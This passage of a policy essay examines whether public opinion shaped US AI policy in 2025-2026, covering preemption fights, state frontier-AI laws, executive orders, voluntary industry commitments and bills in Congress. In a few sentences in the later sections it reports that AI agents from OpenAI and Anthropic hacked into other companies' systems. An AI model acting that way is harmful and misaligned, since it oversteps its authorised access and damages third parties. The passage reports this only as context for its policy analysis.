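TechNet's result doesn't necessarily contradict the others, because its poll offered a national policy, which the moratorium didn't contain. In Common Sense Media's poll, 73 per cent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Annenberg, which had no stake in the dispute, later found that far more people wanted the federal government to take the lead than wanted the states to. The polls are therefore good evidence that voters disliked a ban with nothing in its place, but they provide little evidence that voters would object to strong national rules that replaced state ones.

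Both sides also wrote questions that favoured their own position. Echelon asked whether states should have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade", and 81 per cent agreed that they shouldn't. TechNet gave no "unsure" option for its main question. It then reminded respondents repeatedly that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills, asked mostly about the drawbacks of state laws, and repeated the main question. Support for a national policy rose from 71 to 76 per cent, a small gain for such one-sided questions, though support was already high.

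The Institute's wording was the plainest, mentioning neither children nor China. In its poll, 36 per cent of voters were strongly opposed and 7 per cent were strongly in favour.

Opposition was weaker among Republicans, though Echelon still found them against the provision by 50 per cent to 31. In the Institute for Family Studies' November poll, 43 per cent of Trump's voters opposed preemption, 25 per cent supported it and 32 per cent weren't sure. The institute announced "majorities across parties", but 43 per cent is only a plurality. Still, a Republican senator who voted to delete the moratorium had little to fear from Republican voters.

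### Why the Senate removed it

Four political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst noted after the vote that senators had acted in line with most Americans, "whatever motivated" them (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). In their poll that April, 58 per cent of respondents favoured strict government regulation of AI, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. The vote therefore matched public opinion, but the political scientists left open whether opinion had any effect on it.

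The timing suggests that public opposition alone wasn't enough to defeat the moratorium. A majority already opposed it around the time the House passed it, and polls in May and June found about the same level of opposition. Because opinion hardly changed, it can't explain why the House accepted the provision and the Senate rejected it six weeks later. But more people in politics were paying attention by then. According to the Institute for Family Studies, Americans were unaware of the provision when the House voted. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict this pattern, in which business does well until an issue attracts wide attention.

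Much of the public opposition to the moratorium came from state officials. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. They had an interest in defending their own powers and might have objected to a similar ban on almost any subject. The governors' opposition in particular made it politically safe for Republican senators to oppose a measure that the White House supported.

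But state power can't have been Blackburn's main concern, because for about a day she was willing to suspend most state AI laws for five years. She abandoned the deal because she doubted that its exemptions for children and artists would hold. Artists mattered locally, since Tennessee has a large music industry and a law protecting performers from AI imitations. Child-safety and creators' groups therefore probably did the most to cause the final collapse, though they could do so only because the vote was already close.

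Senate procedure also helped the opponents. The Byrd Rule led Cruz to attach the ban to broadband money, though it did not remove the ban from the bill before senators voted. Reconciliation bills also end in a long session in which any senator can force a vote on an amendment, so party leaders couldn't keep the amendment to remove the ban off the floor.

Trump's restraint may also have mattered. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, said he texted the president, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks, Cruz and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. When reporters later asked about Sacks's view, the White House replied that Trump fully supported the bill without the provision (Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025)). Nobody can know how many senators would still have opposed the provision if Trump had threatened them as he did over other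 votes.

The result also counts against the simplest version of the lobbying explanation. Deleting the provision was a defeat for Microsoft and Meta, which had made the moratorium a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). But the vote wasn't a clear victory for average citizens over organised interests, because unions, churches, the conservative Heritage Foundation and some technology companies had organised against the moratorium. Gilens and Page would expect a change with that many organised opponents to fail even if the public had no influence.

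### Whether senators mentioned the public

Direct evidence that public opinion constrained the Senate would be a senator explaining a vote by citing a poll or calls from constituents. The leading opponents mostly cited particular laws instead. Cantwell said that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws" and mentioned robocalls and deepfakes (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Blackburn told the Senate that Washington had failed to protect children and copyright, while the states had passed laws. Her later article presented the result as a win for "Children, Creators, and Conservatives" (Senator Marsha Blackburn's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025)).

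The polls did reach people in Washington. Before the vote, the trade publication PYMNTS reported the Institute's survey and a petition with more than 60,000 signatures. The Senate Commerce Committee's web page *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quoted the Institute's article, but the quoted passage was about laws against pornographic deepfakes.

Activists also urged voters to contact their senators. Davis appeared on Steve Bannon's podcast and asked viewers to call and demand the rejection of an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. Pressure like this is a form of public opinion, but it comes from a small number of people who care a great deal, so a senator learns little from it about what most people in the state think.

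Comparing senators' votes with opinion in their states can't settle whether public opinion constrained them, because almost all voted the same way. The private vote counts that party leaders kept in the last days of June, when some Republicans were still undecided, would be much more useful.

Catastrophic risk played only a small part in the debate. Among prominent opponents, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, came closest to raising it when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Yet the vote mattered a great deal for frontier AI, because the moratorium would have blocked the two state laws on catastrophic risk that followed within six months.

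### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model they release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

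New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought the two closer. Starting in January 2027, large developers must write and publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws are meant to prevent catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, a power outage or a large-scale hack, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Neither state requires the government to test a model or approve its release. A company can comply by writing down a policy and following it, so both laws are weaker than the compulsory government testing that most voters preferred in the AI Policy Institute's poll. They do restore some of the reporting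 in two states that Trump cancelled nationally. Because the largest AI companies operate in both states and can't easily run a separate safety programme for each, the laws will probably have a national effect.

Illinois legislators went further in 2026, almost unanimously passing a bill that added an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. Republican legislators therefore voted for the kind of rules that a Republican president was trying to stop. In June, the bill was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's signature.

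### From the defence bill to an executive order

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, showed interest in putting preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress passes one every year, so a provision inside it is hard to vote against. But this bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Democratic senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren reminded their colleagues that Democrats therefore had "direct control" over whether a moratorium became law, and urged them to oppose any defence bill that included one (Markey and Warren). Supporters failed again when the provision didn't make it into the bill, according to Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*.

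On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that repeated the aim of "global AI dominance" and called for sustaining it through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" (Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Even in TechNet's poll that November, only 17 per cent of voters wanted the president to decide AI policy, while 49 per cent preferred Congress (TechNet).

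A president can't cancel a state law by order. Only a federal statute, a valid federal regulation or a court can do that, so Trump told his officials to look for ways to use each of them:

- The attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. Its arguments could include that a law burdens trade between states, which the Constitution leaves largely to Congress, or conflicts with existing federal rules.
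- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. States on it would lose part of their BEAD money, the funds left over after paying for broadband networks.
- Other agencies would consider giving discretionary grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or promised not to enforce it while they received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that overrides state ones.
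- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when federal law against deceiving consumers overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

The reporting standard is the biggest threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both depend on companies disclosing information. Trump also told the Commerce Department to look for disclosure requirements that might violate companies' freedom of speech.

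The order became known for its exemptions, which include child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. But these apply only to the bill that Trump asked his advisers to draft for Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law, although the White House said separately that it wouldn't target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

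### What the order achieved in its first year

By late April 2026 the Commerce Department still hadn't published its list, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The delay held up two other measures, because the loss of broadband money applied to states on the list and the FCC's 90-day deadline would begin only when the list appeared.

The first court case concerned a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to disclose and prevent bias in AI systems used for mortgages, university admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the suit by 24 April, saying that such laws force AI models "to produce false results or promote ideological bias". Jenner & Block thought the department's intervention could well have resulted from Trump's order, although the department's announcement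 didn't mention the task force.

Colorado's legislature replaced the law before any court ruled. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new version, signed on 14 May, removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). This may be the order's best example of success, since the state weakened its law while the federal government was suing over it. But governors in several states had already vetoed or held back broad AI laws they thought were too hard on the industry, so Colorado might have weakened its law anyway. The FTC's draft policy statement, published in July, used Colorado's law as its main example, though the state had already repealed it (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

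A second case tested the promise about protecting people from harm. Minnesota had passed a law that fines companies up to $500,000 per violation if they let users make fake nude images of real people. Only one legislator opposed it. xAI sued, and the Justice Department sided with the company, arguing that the law went much further than federal ones and could stifle AI. In September a federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend the law during the case (Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). He left the free-speech question for later, but gave weight to the state having acted "democratically and nearly unanimously", which is about as close as any official in this dispute came to citing public opinion as a reason.

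Neither case concerned rules for frontier AI, and by the end of November no court had accepted the administration's theories of preemption. States didn't seem deterred. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and states as different as Idaho and Connecticut passed laws on chatbots. Many of the new bills were narrower than earlier ones, perhaps because of the order or because narrow bills are easier to pass.

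Congress had passed no preemption law by then. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have blocked certain state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft drew heavy criticism from both parties. The same day, a group that campaigns against large technology companies released polls from the two sponsors' districts and reported wide majorities against weakening protection from catastrophic AI risk (Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026)).

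On 19 November Trahan proposed changing their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that stronger state laws would survive. The election is a simpler explanation for this than a response to the poll five months earlier, because Democrats had just won the House and she no longer needed as many Republican votes there. The election also reflected public opinion, though mostly on issues other than AI.

Preemption failed in Congress in large part because its supporters were the ones who needed to pass a law. States could already regulate AI, so preemption's opponents, who had most of the public behind them, only had to prevent agreement. Supporters of mandatory federal testing for frontier models face the same obstacles because they also need a new law. Trump could start suing states without a vote in Congress, and he did so despite public opposition to preemption.

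## A second test of constraint: federal steps on AI safety in 2026

Unlike the supporters of preemption, Trump could act on frontier AI without a new law, so his decisions in 2026 are a harder test of whether public opinion constrains policy. At the start of the year, the administration still relied on the voluntary testing proposed in the Action Plan to deal with dangerous models. By early December, officials had held back models from two leading companies, and six companies had promised Trump to hire outside safety auditors. Policy had moved some way towards what most voters tell pollsters they want, though Trump still said he opposed regulation.

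### The June order

By spring, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, had suggested vetting AI models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to the legal publication Just Security. Officials drafted an executive order, and Trump planned to sign it on 21 May. He called off the signing hours beforehand, saying that he didn't like "certain aspects" of the text. Just Security attributed the cancellation to fears that the order would slow American companies competing with China. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Trump had reportedly taken calls from Sacks, by then the former AI czar, and from other technology leaders.

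On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker version of the May draft. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The signed order gives it up to 30, so voters who wanted stricter testing got less than the draft would have given them. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The change came after companies objected, which is about as strong as public evidence of lobbying's influence gets, though a president afraid of losing to China might have cut the period anyway.

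The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure in four steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
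3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence. Just Security argued in a separate article that he couldn't lawfully have created such a licence without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

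The June procedure gives officials more access than Biden's reporting duty did, because they can use the model themselves instead of reading a company's test results. But it covers only hacking, while Biden had also asked about biological weapons and models that copy themselves. In the order, Trump gave national security, the protection of computer systems and "global AI dominance" as his reasons, and didn't mention public concern. He attributed America's lead to his refusal to burden the industry with rules.

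### A licence in all but name

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Americans probably lost access too because a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to switch a model off for everyone. The models returned on 1 July, according to Conner (2026) in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*.

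The department's motive is in dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't very frightened of the model and wanted to hurt Anthropic, which had been feuding with them for almost a year over limits on military use of Claude. That became harder to believe on 26 June, when OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, a decision it made under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials are unlikely to have acted out of dislike for OpenAI, since its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Still, officials forced Anthropic to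 withdraw models already on sale and only pressed OpenAI to delay one, so the feud may have affected how harshly they treated Anthropic.

*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the government now licensed frontier models in practice, and commentators on both left and right reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning technology think tank FAI, describes the system this way, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A developer may legally skip the review, but after June it knows that officials can take a model off the market, though not what would make them do so. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene case by case without clear rules.

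The rules remained unclear partly because the administration kept them secret. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued to get a copy. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the case. In mid-October Conner still couldn't determine which models the framework covered or whether companies could share them with other governments.

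### The "hoax" and the pollster's memo

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and industry leaders began calling for a slower pace and for regulation. On 14 September, Trump called both the warnings and the opposition to data centres a hoax, saying that data centres "make people wealthy".

Also on 14 September, his longtime pollster, Tony Fabrizio, sent Republican candidates a two-page memo with nearly the opposite message. Isenstadt (2026), in *Trump pollster gives GOP a data center survival guide*, reports that Fabrizio called unqualified support for more AI data centres "a losing position". He told candidates to begin by accepting voters' worries about bills, the power grid and water, and then to refuse to back projects that make families subsidise them. He said they should support building only where companies supply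 their own power and protect local water. He advised against opening with jobs or China, the administration's main arguments.

Fabrizio's polling supported this. Registered voters opposed building more data centres without conditions by 65 per cent to 24, but 61 per cent would allow building with conditions and 28 per cent wanted a ban. He insisted that candidates present the conditions as enforceable, not as promises from technology companies, so that each would look like "the person imposing rules on them".

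The memo shows that polls on one AI issue had reached the president's political operation and changed its advice. The passages Isenstadt quotes don't mention testing frontier models. The memo also shows that the advice had little effect on what Trump himself said, though candidates facing election were more flexible. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wanted to slow AI development so that the government could catch up, and proposed a one-year halt to new data centres in the state, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026).

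On 19 September Trump listed the campaign against AI among the hoaxes he blamed on Democrats. In the same post he promised an "AI Force" and a new AI czar (Stan, 2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*). He was responding to worry about AI while denying that it had any basis.

### What the companies signed

Ten days after that post, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met technology executives at the White House. Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The table lists its terms, as reported in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It also lists deadlines that the companies and officials agreed on 3 December, reported by the Chinese technology site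 IT之家 in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended | Standards by the end of January 2027 |
| Staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems | Internal safety team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
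| A board committee to review the internal and external auditors' reports | 31 January 2027 |

The companies will thus hire their auditors about a month before they must finish the standards that the auditors will check. Each company also chooses its auditor and writes its own standards. Firms also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors apply accounting rules that the firms didn't write. In early December, the companies and officials still hadn't fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor.

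A company that breaks the Joint Commitment faces no legal penalty, and none of the four promises lets an official hold back a model. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies do have some reason to be careful, since one that causes a disaster may lose its customers and face ruinous lawsuits. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, and a catastrophe could cost other people far more than that. It is also hard to see how rivals would police each other when each auditor reports to the audited company's own board.

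Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves. The companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed that the document was only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility of a law, writing that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps". But earlier that day Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI and rejected calls for guardrails.

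The accord shows more about what the administration opposes than about what it wants. In September Trump accepted private auditors but didn't require companies to hire them, so he evidently objected to compulsion itself rather than to government testers.

### From October to December

Trump announced the promised force on 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner. It is a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By mid-October it had begun work, with a 120-day timetable, and had told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An instruction from a task force depends mostly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the White House, whereas the reporting duty that Trump cancelled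 in January 2025 rested on a statute.

In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, just over two weeks after the midterms, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Both statements describe roughly the same policy, in which the government manages risk by agreement and avoids general rules, but the first is much friendlier to people who want safeguards.

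The task force's leaders then met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the agreement as a "nonbinding accord", so a company that missed a deadline would break no law. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports the same end-of-year deadline for hiring auditors. Whether the companies meet it will be the first real evidence of how much a moral obligation constrains them.

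### Which cause fits the movement best

Several possible causes of these steps, including public opinion, were present at the same time, but timing can rule some out. The hacking incidents that companies disclosed from July onwards can't explain the June order or the action against Anthropic, although fear of the same hacking abilities can. Majority support for safety rules existed long before policy changed, so, as with the moratorium, it can't by itself explain the timing. The approaching election could have made officials pay more attention to that support.

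Stated reasons are weaker evidence, since politicians choose them for an audience. The June order cites national security. The Associated Press, in a report carried by NPR, described the September meeting as "aimed at addressing Americans' fears about the technology". That is the AP's wording, not Trump's, but it fits the event. Trump spent about half an hour answering questions on the driveway with the executives lined up behind him. When a reporter asked whether data centres would hurt Republicans, he replied that the companies would make communities happy.

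A better method is to ask how likely each piece of evidence would be under each cause. With V for pressure from voters and S for concern about security, the rule is:

New odds of V against S = old odds × P(evidence given V) ÷ P(evidence given S)

The secrecy of the August framework suggests that officials were motivated more by security than by public opinion. Officials who wanted to please voters would seldom hide a popular policy, perhaps one time in ten, while officials worried about hackers might hide it half the time. If the two explanations were equally likely to begin with, the secrecy makes security five times as likely as public opinion. These probabilities are guesses, but only quite strange ones would reverse the result. The date of the Joint Commitment hardly changes the odds, because an announcement five weeks before an election and after a summer of hacking incidents fits both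 explanations.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, before the midterms | Public, popular steps before 3 November and less interest afterwards | The staged meeting in September; softer words about guardrails | The secret framework; deadlines set a month after the vote |
| New cyber abilities and security incidents | Steps against hacking, whatever the date | The June test covers only cyberattacks; the Joint Commitment mentions hacking | Trump's "hoax" remark two months after OpenAI's disclosure |
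| Companies' calls for a slowdown | Limits on the pace of development, or rules for everyone | The companies drafted and signed the September terms | No limit on pace, and no law |

Concern about cyberattacks best explains the government's actions in June. It arose early enough to have prompted them, and it matches the content of the order. It also explains why officials held back models made by both a company they disliked and one whose president had given generously.

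Trump's actions in September are harder to explain by the incidents alone, because he dismissed the warnings in the middle of the month and signed a safety document two weeks later. The election was closer by then, and his pollster had just told his party that it was losing an argument about AI. But bad news about security also kept arriving, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the meeting. Duball linked the document both to the incidents and to appeals from the companies, which had a motive to make them, since promises they had written themselves might spare them a law written by others.

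The causes could also have worked together, if the incidents frightened voters and politicians then feared the voters' reaction. The polls give this only limited support, because Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life showed no rise over the summer. The incidents may have made AI more prominent without changing many minds. Even campaigners put the incidents before public opinion. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies opened with the summer's incidents and whistleblowers. It mentioned "rising public concern" only near the end, as a reason to leave strong state laws alone.

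Internal documents would be better evidence than any of this. A White House memo with polling on frontier testing, dated between 14 and 29 September, would be strong evidence that voters had influence. Fabrizio's memo comes closest, but it concerns bills and water rather than frontier testing.

### Words, procedures and binding rules

Public opinion probably had its greatest effect on what Trump said, and even that effect was modest. He went from "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails" in under two months, during a campaign in which AI was hurting his party. He had dropped the softer tone by 19 November, as one would expect if the election had produced it. But that comparison rests on two remarks to different audiences, and he had also attacked guardrails in late September, when the election was just as much on his mind.

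On voluntary procedures, public opinion may have helped bring about the Joint Commitment, or at least the decision to announce it in front of cameras, but it probably had little to do with the June framework. The December deadlines count somewhat against a purely electoral motive, because officials who only wanted a headline before the vote could have let the matter drop afterward. Canes-Wrone's theory of when presidents follow opinion would also predict any such movement before the midterms. But the task force already had a timetable, and Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, so officials had new reasons to show that self-regulation was working.

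The administration adopted no general rule on frontier AI, so there is no sign that public opinion produced a binding one. The closest it came was its use of export controls, which did bind Anthropic. By the summer, officials were reviewing some powerful models before release, which resembles the compulsory review that voters had preferred by about three to one, but very little suggests that public opinion led to the reviews. The procedure was also secret, and officials could enforce it against one company and waive it for another, whereas voters had chosen a requirement that would apply to every developer of the most advanced models.

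### Three proposals in Congress

A general requirement would have to come from Congress, which had produced many bills but no law. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of them would have required advanced developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits. That month, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. At the end of September, Johnson said that technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

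By 4 December there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan (D) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
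| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test a model before its developer used it, even internally. This matters because several of the summer's incidents involved unreleased models. Developers would be liable if a model's unintended actions harmed a third party. The regulator could also order a company to keep humans meaningfully in charge of its research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Schiff's MONITOR Act would give a legal basis to the licensing that officials already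 practise. The two other bills would use independent testers, which fits the preference Gallup found for outside experts over government ones.

All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in force, unlike the June draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte that Roll Call described. Their first FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July with audits and incident reporting, still aimed at uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Dropping that aim reduced Republican support. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill, and in early December the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

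Members of Congress cite voters on this subject more openly than the White House does. In essays for Transformer, Trahan argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters are asking for, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican representative, argued that his party should respond to voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Both may have had other motives, but their essays are the clearest cases so far of federal politicians citing public opinion as a reason to regulate frontier AI.

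The election improved the proposals' chances, but none is likely to pass soon. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers and can schedule votes, but they will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Trump opposed federal legislation as recently as September. If he vetoes a bill, supporters will need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

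The companies may also disagree about the details. Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. Hashim wrote as a critic who wants strict rules, but a weaker bill backed by a company known for safety would give hesitant legislators an easy alternative.

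Most of the SAFE AI Act, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would also take effect only 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it after July 2027, the next president would put most of it into practice.
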